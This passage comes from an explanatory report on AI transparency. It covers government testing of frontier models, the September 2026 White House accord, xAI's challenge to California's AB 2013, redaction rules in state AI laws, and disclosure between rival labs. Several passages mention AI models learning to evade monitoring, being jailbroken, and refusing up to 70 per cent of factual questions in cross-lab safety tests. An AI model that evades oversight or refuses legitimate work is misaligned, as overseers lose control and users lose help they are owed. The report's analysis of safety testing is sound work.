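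The letter also warns that the process includes the power to deny or restrict public access to models. The order disclaims any power to require a permit, but a company that wants government contracts might still hesitate to release a model that officials disliked. Outsiders would need to see the framework, and probably some record of how officials had applied it, to judge how voluntary it is.

The signatories accept that the government may have to withhold some parts. It seems right to withhold the threshold and the tests but publish the rules about who may read the results. If the NSA published its threshold and tests, developers could tune a model to score just below the limit, and foreign hackers could learn which skills the agency considers decisive. A rule about who may read a test result reveals nothing about the result, so it's hard to see what a rival or a spy would gain from it.

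### What a government can do with the results

Officials can use classified knowledge to interpret test results in ways that outside evaluators can't. Suppose an attack on a power grid has five difficult steps, and intelligence agencies know that a hostile group has mastered all but one. An outside evaluator finds that a model can do one of the five and reports a reassuring score of 20 per cent. If that is the step the group lacks, the model is very dangerous. A model that could do only the other four steps would score 80 per cent and hardly help the group. METR couldn't tell these cases apart without the intelligence, and the agencies couldn't publish their reasons for judging the first model more dangerous.

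A government can also act on what it learns without publishing its findings. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's software makes the hospital safer, even if the hospital never learns which model found the flaw. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and distribute the fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A few weeks' warning is valuable for this work even if the public never hears about the test.

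The warning is less useful for other dangers. The order's classified tests measure only hacking ability, and officials would learn little from a month with a finished model about how carefully its developer trained it or uses it internally. CAISI's tests cover national security more broadly, but the order doesn't mention CAISI, and it is unclear how the two routes relate.

### Leaks, records requests and later jobs

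Foreign spies target governments, and leaks become more likely as more agencies get access. The damage would depend on what officials hold. If they test a model through the developer's servers, a thief might get transcripts and scores. But an agency is unlikely to send classified questions to a company's ordinary API, so some classified tests may need a copy of the weights on government machines. An enclave like the one in Google's pilot could reduce the risk of theft, at least for models small enough to fit. The order gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

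Public-records requests are probably a smaller threat. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for federal records, but it exempts properly classified records, as well as trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. These exemptions should protect most of what a developer hands over. Unclassified scores are less clearly covered, because officials produce them by running the tests themselves. The exemptions also mean that a journalist who asked for the results would often get nothing.

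Officials who later join a rival are harder to guard against. Few people know how to test frontier models, and AI companies are keen to hire them. An official who has seen a model improve enormously with no extra computation could help a new employer without copying any files, simply by suggesting which line of research to try next, and nobody could prove where the idea came from. The government could bar testers from working for a competing developer for a year, by which time many of the secrets would have lost their value, but this would make good testers harder to recruit.

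Developers may also worry that agencies will use the information for purposes other than safety. NIST already lists one such purpose for its agreements, understanding "the state of international AI competition." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so when it finds that a model is very good at hacking, it may want to use that ability as well as worry about it. Other agencies could use a poor test result when they decide what to buy or whom to sue. A company that expected this would have good reason to share less, which it can do under a voluntary scheme but not under a law that requires it to report to a regulator.

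Secrecy also leaves the public worse informed than METR's readers. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could at least say that the company had removed most of the best evidence. The government has not promised to disclose anything comparable about its own tests. If a covered model comes out after 30 days of access, customers may assume that officials were satisfied, though they may have objected and had no power to stop the release.

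A short notice after launch could correct this. It could state that the government had tested the model, how long the testing lasted, whether safeguards were in place, and whether any serious concerns remained. Rivals would learn very little from it about how to build a better model. They might learn that the model had crossed the NSA's threshold, but by then they could test the launched model themselves.

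### Sharing with other countries' institutes

American officials may also want to share results abroad, since people in other countries will use the same models. AI safety institutes from several countries have formed an international network and agreed at its first meeting to share research and test results "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the American and British institutes should share, since they have the most to share because frontier developers are based in their countries.

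Sharing could help institutes agree on how to test models, so companies would face fewer conflicting demands. It could also reduce duplicated work and reassure countries that might be harmed by an accident elsewhere.

The main drawback is that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a document, the chance that at least one did would be about 18 per cent. Company secrets would spread along with the test results. Thurnherr points out that leaked results could guide competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising, and that detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help people misuse a model. Companies that lost trust in their home institute might then share less with it, and an institute with no legal power to demand information may not know what to ask for.

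Thurnherr proposes sorting information by whether it might be proprietary and whether a leak would increase risks to national security:

| Category | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for evaluations and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research; detailed test methods; forecasts; test results once a model is out | Decide case by case |
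| "High trust" | Test results before a model is out; access to unreleased models; companies' cyber incidents; weights and algorithmic secrets | Don't share with the network by default; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

Waiting until launch makes commercial sense but is worse for safety, because foreign institutes would learn about a danger only once their own citizens could use the model. The home institute could send an earlier warning without the commercial details. For instance, it could tell allies that a new model can break a type of software they use, without giving the model's name or score. Allies might guess who the developer is, but they would learn little about its methods.

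Keeping results within one or two institutes also has a scientific drawback. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" if institutes avoid all duplication, and argues that some results need scrutiny from several institutes. A foreign institute can't repeat a test on a model it has no access to. The US framework might admit foreign governments as trusted partners, but Axios couldn't establish whether it does. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond.

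### Auditors under the September accord

The administration's next agreement relied on private auditors. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document as calling for four layers of control:

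- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

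On 3 December the companies, with xAI now represented by its owner SpaceX, agreed to deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

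The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, which is a little awkward. As Cotra argued about AI audits in general, an auditor needs a precise claim to test. The board committees may also hold their first reviews before the auditors have found anything.

The only reasonably clear part of the auditors' terms is that they report to the board committee. Neither the published accounts of the accord nor the December commitments mention a report to the government or the public. They also don't specify whether auditors can read chains of thought, inspect training records or interview staff. Nor do they specify what auditors must keep secret, or whether an auditor who finds a serious danger may tell anyone else if the board does nothing.

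A listed company's auditors also deal with a committee of its board, but investors can read their signed opinion in the annual report. The accord, as reported, has no equivalent. A company could apparently meet the commitment by hiring either an evaluator with the right to publish its conclusions, as METR had in its November assessment of Anthropic, or one that may speak only to the board.

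## xAI's trade secret suit and the redaction rules in AI laws

The White House accord relies on companies to keep their word. A legislature can instead order developers to publish information, as California did in 2024 with Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which makes them describe their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the law, arguing in part that it would destroy the company's trade secrets. The case is about training data, but much of the legal reasoning would also apply to test results. Later laws on frontier AI mostly avoid this dispute by letting developers redact trade secrets, so the public may learn less.

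### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that the summary must cover. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and what the data do for the system
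- the kinds of data and the number of data points, with estimates allowed for datasets that keep changing
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether they include personal information or other people's intellectual property
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
- when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data

The law covers both free and paid systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence, but it has no exception for trade secrets, probably because a high-level summary shouldn't need one. California now defends the law on similar grounds, arguing that it requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

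*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company that has invented a better rule for filtering its data. The company could disclose that it filters the data without disclosing the rule. OpenAI's summary is about as general, listing broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, and dating the start of collection to around 2018. A rival would learn almost nothing from that, but a customer might not learn much either.

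xAI filed its suit on 29 December 2025 and posted a summary of its own the next day, which it says reveals no secrets. It fears that the state will demand more. AB 2013 sets no penalties, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

### Whether publication takes property

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Since 1984, American courts have accepted that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that the sources and amounts of the company's data, and its methods for cleaning that data, are trade secrets. For instance, many developers might train a model for lawyers on court websites. A company that found a less obvious source would have an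 advantage until its rivals learned of it and collected the same material.

xAI claims first that the law is a "per se" taking, in which the government simply appropriates property, as when it builds a road across someone's land. If a court agreed, it wouldn't need to weigh the public benefit. xAI reasons that the power to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so an owner forced to publish has nothing left. Hattingh knows of no company that has won this argument about a trade secret. It fits awkwardly, because the state would destroy the secret without acquiring anything for itself.

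The alternative claim is a regulatory taking, in which a rule leaves the owner in possession but badly damages what the property is worth. Courts weigh three factors, which come from a 1978 case about New York's Penn Central railway company:

| Factor | xAI's argument | Hattingh's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | Rivals could fill the gaps in their own data, and the secret would lose its value | A high-level summary would probably do little damage |
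| Character of the government's action | The law helps competitors, while consumers can't use the information | Users and researchers could look for bias, privacy problems and test questions that leaked into training |
| Reasonable investment-backed expectation | xAI began investing in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill | States have long made companies disclose facts about their products, and AI rules were still unsettled |

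The factors have no fixed weights, so the outcome is hard to predict. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about an Oregon law on drug prices, the Ninth Circuit found that none of the three factors supported the drug companies. The same court is now hearing xAI's case.

### Monsanto and reasonable expectations

The third factor is whether an owner had good reason, when it spent its money, to think that the law would protect the result. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Hattingh (2025) uses it in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* to explain what states can still do about AI.

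Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the government had promised to keep some of those data confidential. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could publish information to protect health or the environment. The court held that publishing the data submitted under the promise would take Monsanto's property. This did not apply to data submitted after the change, because Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to submit the data anyway. Even for the earlier data, the remedy was compensation, not a ban on publication. xAI stresses that AB 2013 offers no compensation.

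A disclosure rule that a company knows about in advance may be fair to the company and still discourage research, because the company can take the rule into account before it invests. Suppose a company could spend $10 million to find a new source of data that would keep it ahead of its rivals for two years, and that this lead would be worth $30 million. If a legislature forces it to publish the source just after it has spent the money, it loses $30 million that it had good reason to expect. If the rule already exists and would cut the lead to six months, the lead is worth only about $7.5 million, so the company won't spend the $10 million. Nobody has taken anything from the company, but the new source goes undiscovered.

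AB 2013 has been law for only part of xAI's history. A legislator introduced the bill in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September:

| xAI's model | First release | Status of AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed but not in force |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed but not in force |

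xAI's claim looks strongest for Grok-1 and fairly weak for Grok-3 and Grok-4 under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, although the later models may use data that xAI gathered earlier. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that a company can avoid it by staying out. Hattingh concedes that this argument is much weaker for models already on sale when the law passed, since a company can't withdraw them retroactively.

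Courts disagree about how much secrecy an owner can expect without an explicit promise. In 2002 a different appeals court struck down a law that would have let Massachusetts publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret, and the court thought this was enough. In the Oregon case, by contrast, Judge Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed, because Oregon's trade secret law had long included an exception for the public interest.

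The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to hear that case. The industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), complains in the petition that under the ruling a drugmaker can never bring a takings claim over its trade secrets. On 22 June the justices asked for the federal government's views, Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

### The free speech claim

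xAI also argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. This claim doesn't depend on whether the information is secret. It depends mainly on how strictly the courts decide to examine the law:

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without demanding more than necessary | The trial judge |
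| The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest and no undue burden; it covers only factual, uncontroversial statements in commerce | California and its supporters |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, compares the summaries to ingredient lists on food. It notes that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison in court when arguing about trade secrets. xAI objects that it has no commercial motive to publish the summaries, but food companies have no commercial motive to advertise their saturated fat either, which is partly why labelling laws exist.

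xAI's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against another Californian disclosure law. That law would have made social media companies explain how they handled disputed categories of content. The court thought this would force them to reveal opinions on divisive political questions. AB 2013 asks for facts about data, which seems quite different. xAI also argues that the exemptions for security and aircraft systems favour some viewpoints over others, but these look more like judgments about which systems ordinary consumers use.

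LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that until recently courts usually applied the *Zauderer* test to factual disclosures by businesses. Courts became less sure when they could apply it after the Supreme Court, in 2018, struck down notices that California required in pregnancy centres.

### The rulings to date

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains the decision claim by claim. Bernal agreed that xAI could sue, because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. He also accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found xAI's account too general. The company had admitted that many developers' datasets overlap, and it hadn't alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way.

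A company in this position has to describe its secret precisely without giving it away. Courts can make this easier by sealing evidence, and xAI itself cites protective orders that judges have issued for training data in other cases.

xAI did better on speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He didn't believe xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, but he had too little evidence to decide whether California was asking for more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which isn't enough for an injunction. He also rejected the claim that the law was too vague, noting that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

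xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, although the judges' reasoning could influence other disclosure laws.

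### What would apply to evaluation results

A developer that challenged a law on publishing evaluation results would also have to identify a specific secret. This could be difficult for a model already on sale, because customers can run many of the same tests. It could be easier for an unreleased model because, as Hattingh (2025) points out, the mere fact that a company has achieved a certain capability could be a trade secret.

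xAI's motion would be awkward for a developer that wanted to hide its results. It argues that consumers care how well a model performs and not what data went into it. It also describes reports from developers or outside certifiers as far more useful to them than raw data. It was referring to results that help customers choose a product, and a test of whether a model can help make a weapon has a different purpose. But the public interest in the second kind is greater, which would help the state when a court weighed the character of its action.

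The free speech reasoning is harder to apply to evaluation reports. Bernal treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, but a report about a model that a company uses only internally doesn't describe anything for sale. It also matters whether a report states facts or opinions, because in *X Corp.* the court objected to making companies reveal their opinions. "The model completed 12 of 50 hacking exercises" is a factual statement, while "the risk is acceptable" is a judgement. A law that required scores and test methods might therefore be easier to defend than one that required a company's view of catastrophic risk, even though rivals might learn more from the scores.

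Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry more about a broad ruling on free speech than about the takings claim. A takings ruling would do less damage to the main frontier AI laws, because those laws already let developers withhold trade secrets.

### Redaction rules in frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

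Hattingh (2025) compared the state bills as they stood in September 2025, and the rows for New York and Illinois give the redaction rules from those versions. Lawmakers kept working on both bills, so the rows show each state's approach but not necessarily its final wording.

| | Who gets the full text | What the public version may omit | Must the developer justify it? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
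| California, SB 53 | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | Trade secrets; details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything other laws require it to withhold | Yes, as far as it can without revealing what it removed | No special procedure for contesting a redaction |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025 bill) | The attorney general and the homeland security division, on request | Much the same | Yes, with the same limit | Those officials, though with no procedure for contesting a redaction |
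| Illinois, SB 315 (redaction rules from the 2025 bill) | The attorney general, on request | Much the same | Yes, with the same limit | The attorney general, and an independent auditor every year |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | Not to the public | The AI Office, which can demand more information and test the model |

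The American laws require developers to publish a document but let them remove parts of it. Companies that sign the European code first report in confidence to the regulator, the AI Office. They give it their safety framework and, usually by the time they release a model, a report on the model's risks. They may redact these only where national security law requires it. They then publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. EU officials should therefore see much more than American state officials, but the European public could see less than Californians do.

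Developers may find this easier to accept than publication. xAI signed the safety part of the European code, even though it is fighting California over a public summary of its data. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules. But outsiders have to trust the office to read the reports carefully and act on them, much as they have to trust the American agencies that test models under voluntary agreements.

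The EU also requires a public summary of training data. Unlike AB 2013, the Act states in its preamble that the summary should take account of trade secrets and be comprehensive in scope without going into technical detail.

California has a smaller confidential channel. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are exempt from public-records requests, but they are only summaries, so an official couldn't use them to compare a redacted framework with the original.

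In Illinois, outside auditors would have a regular reason to make that comparison. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under the bill that Hattingh examined, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own framework and, to a lesser extent, the redaction rules. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the expertise or interest to settle a disputed trade secret claim, which can take evidence and legal argument. They could probably still identify redactions of information that was already public or that no competitor could use.

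### Whether exemptions can empty the reports

Hattingh (2025) argues that the state bills favour secrecy whenever it conflicts with safety. Suppose a developer invents a very efficient safety test that a rival could copy once it understood the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and readers couldn't judge whether it worked. A better auditor wouldn't help, because the developer has followed the rules and its secret is real.

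A second problem is that companies may label too much information as trade secrets. The definition is broad, and often nobody knows whether information qualifies until a court decides. If officials never test the claim, a company loses nothing by making a doubtful one. The fines may be too small to deter such claims. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that expected to lose $5 million in sales by publishing an embarrassing result would save money by redacting it, even if it were certain to pay the fine, though it might worry about its reputation.

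The duty to justify redactions helps a little, because readers can see that something is missing. Unlike METR's redaction summaries, though, these justifications come from the developer. The developer also may not need to redact much, because it writes the framework and can leave out a sensitive method.

Hattingh proposes two changes. The first would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the precautions against it, although they could still withhold it for security reasons. The second would require developers to send their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after letting the company respond and suggest another way to inform the public. Similar procedures exist for hazardous chemicals, where members of the public can ask for a review, and, in several states,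 for fracking fluids.

The two changes depend on each other. If officials could review redactions but the exemption stayed absolute, they could reject false claims but would still have to accept the redaction of the new safety test. If there were a public-interest exception but no review, the developer would decide what the public needed to know.

Hattingh also worries that, over time, the exemptions will become a property right. If states let AI companies withhold any trade secret for ten years, a company could argue that it had invested in reliance on that practice, as Philip Morris successfully did. A state that then wanted fuller disclosure might have to compensate the company. This isn't certain to happen, because permission to redact a document today is not a promise like the one Monsanto received. But a legislature can easily reduce the risk by writing a public-interest exception into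 the law now, even if the state rarely uses it. Oregon's exception helped to defeat the drug companies' claim even though the regulator had never used it.

Companies reply that this gives the state too much power over what they own. xAI argues that firms won't spend heavily on new methods if they can't keep them, and that disclosure mainly benefits competitors. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, argues more generally that if an idea can be property, the government should pay for it when it forces the owner to publish it. PhRMA's complaint about the Oregon ruling raises a related difficulty. If a vague exception is enough to defeat any expectation of secrecy, every state could add one and never have to compensate anybody.

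The reply is more persuasive about training methods than about safety results, from which a competitor can usually learn less. If an attorney general wrongly orders publication, the secret is permanently lost. The state can later reverse a wrongly accepted redaction, although the public might go without a warning it needed in the meantime. Developers therefore have a reasonable case for asking a court to rule before publication, at least when the information doesn't concern an immediate danger.

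## What rival developers disclose to one another and the public

Frontier AI laws let developers redact trade secrets, so rivals still learn mostly what a company chooses to disclose. Since 2023 the leading companies have disclosed little about training. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023 with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which gave GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams but left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change.

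The GPT-4 Technical Report included a graph of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text. A base model has been through only the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text. To show that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, OpenAI plotted loss against compute. It set GPT-4's compute to 1 so that readers could see that the prediction worked without learning how much compute the model had needed.

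### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can tell one another things in confidence that they wouldn't publish. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly to share safety information. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, all four signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI".

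Under the agreement, a member that found a jailbreak affecting several companies' models could warn the others. Members can also report that a model has gained a worrying ability, such as acting autonomously. But the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover remedies, such as ways to align or control a model. A company could apparently tell its rivals that its model had learned to evade monitoring without sharing the fix. The description also leaves unclear how binding the commitment is.

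The essay uses "safety hoarding" to mean keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons. A company might do this because safety helps it sell to businesses, or because it expects stricter laws and wants to be the first to comply. It might also keep quiet about a technique that works but costs too much, to avoid criticism for not using it. Other reasons for not publishing are innocent, since writing up research takes time and some safety methods also make models more capable.

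The evidence on what companies disclose is anecdotal and mixed. The essay quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, but it also quotes Steven Adler, a former employee, who recalled pushback on several such projects. It cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The clearest case comes from self-driving cars, where people in the industry told researchers that companies kept crash data private as a competitive advantage.

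Competition law also limits what companies can exchange. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. Competitors may share some information, but courts are suspicious of exchanges about prices, costs or future plans, because companies that know these things about one another may compete less hard. For AI developers, such plans include release dates and purchases of computing power. Technical warnings are safer to share. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a jailbreak is quite like a cyber threat.

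An agreement to slow down would be legally riskier than an agreement to share warnings, and safety concerns might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Two developers that privately agreed to delay their next models could face the same objection.

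### Tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each used the other's API, and both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August. The companies measured how the models tended to behave in artificial situations and didn't try to estimate how likely the models were to cause harm in real use.

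Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than its own Claude Opus 4 in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models made few mistakes because they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong.

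The companies gave away few trade secrets, because any customer could already use all six models. Each learned something about how the other tests for safety, which was probably more useful than any secrets disclosed. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults in each other's models, but each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its own models, so both may have softened their criticism.

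That same month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. But a company can use the same queries to test the safety of a rival's model and to learn what capabilities its own next model must surpass.

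### The loss curves

Developers disclosed more sensitive information in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Sutskever was chief scientist when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

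*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. A tester gives the model a text and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss would be 0.84. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.43 would get the same loss.

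Companies guarded their loss curves because loss reflects the quality of their data, model design and algorithms, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. Rivals can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which can give them early notice of a better product. OpenAI's chart included one unreleased model, and Anthropic's included three, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

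OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. A rival can use this graph to see how far behind it is, and in some race models that knowledge makes competitors take more risks. But the graph doesn't show how to achieve the same results. If OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026, a competitor still wouldn't know whether to buy more chips, change its data or redesign its model. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would do much to answer that question.

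Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in a post that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less, 机器之心 reports. This is only an upper limit, but rivals can infer from it that Anthropic owes much of its progress to better methods. The figure also matters to regulators because California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model.

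Only a month earlier, Anthropic had redacted evidence from METR's assessment because it could speed up other developers. Pachocki's post probably influenced Anthropic's decision to publish its own curve. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Once one company has published its curve, it is more noticeable when its rivals have not. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the data and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Kaplan described Anthropic's curve as "responding in kind".

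### Comparing the curves

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company tested its models on its own data and in its own units, so the two graphs don't show which company has the lower loss. OpenAI used code from its own codebase. Code is usually more predictable than prose, so the same model could have a lower loss on one company's test than on the other's.

The units differ because the companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,200 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other splits it into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6.

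Companies could fix the units by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and several OpenAI employees replied that this would be easy. Agreeing on the data is harder. A public text won't work, because one company may have trained on it, and OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic its codebase. An independent body could write a new test and run it on each company's base models in a secure enclave.

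Until then, outsiders can compare a company's models only with its own earlier ones. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, from February 2026. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one.

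This ratio doesn't depend on whether loss is measured per token or per word, because converting between them would multiply both slopes by roughly the same number. The ratio could be wrong if OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it did so between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the graph may not correct for this. If the newer method packs more text into each token, later models would have a higher loss per token, and the early fall would look slower than it was. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

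Even if the measurements are right, loss could fall seven times faster without OpenAI's research becoming seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem with a model codenamed Spud around March 2026, when the curve bends. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. The curve fits this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

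If gw is right, the average over the whole period may be a better guide to the future than the recent slope. On METR's two rates, loss fell by roughly 0.19 in four years, or about 0.05 a year, which is about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. Another year of data would help decide between the explanations, because a company can catch up only once. Data on compute would help sooner. If OpenAI reached each new loss with much less computation than its earlier methods would have needed, better research would be the more likely cause. If it used far more computation, that would explain some of the faster fall.

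### What each company wants to measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both present their curves as a step towards "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, but they disagree about which measure pacing should be based on.

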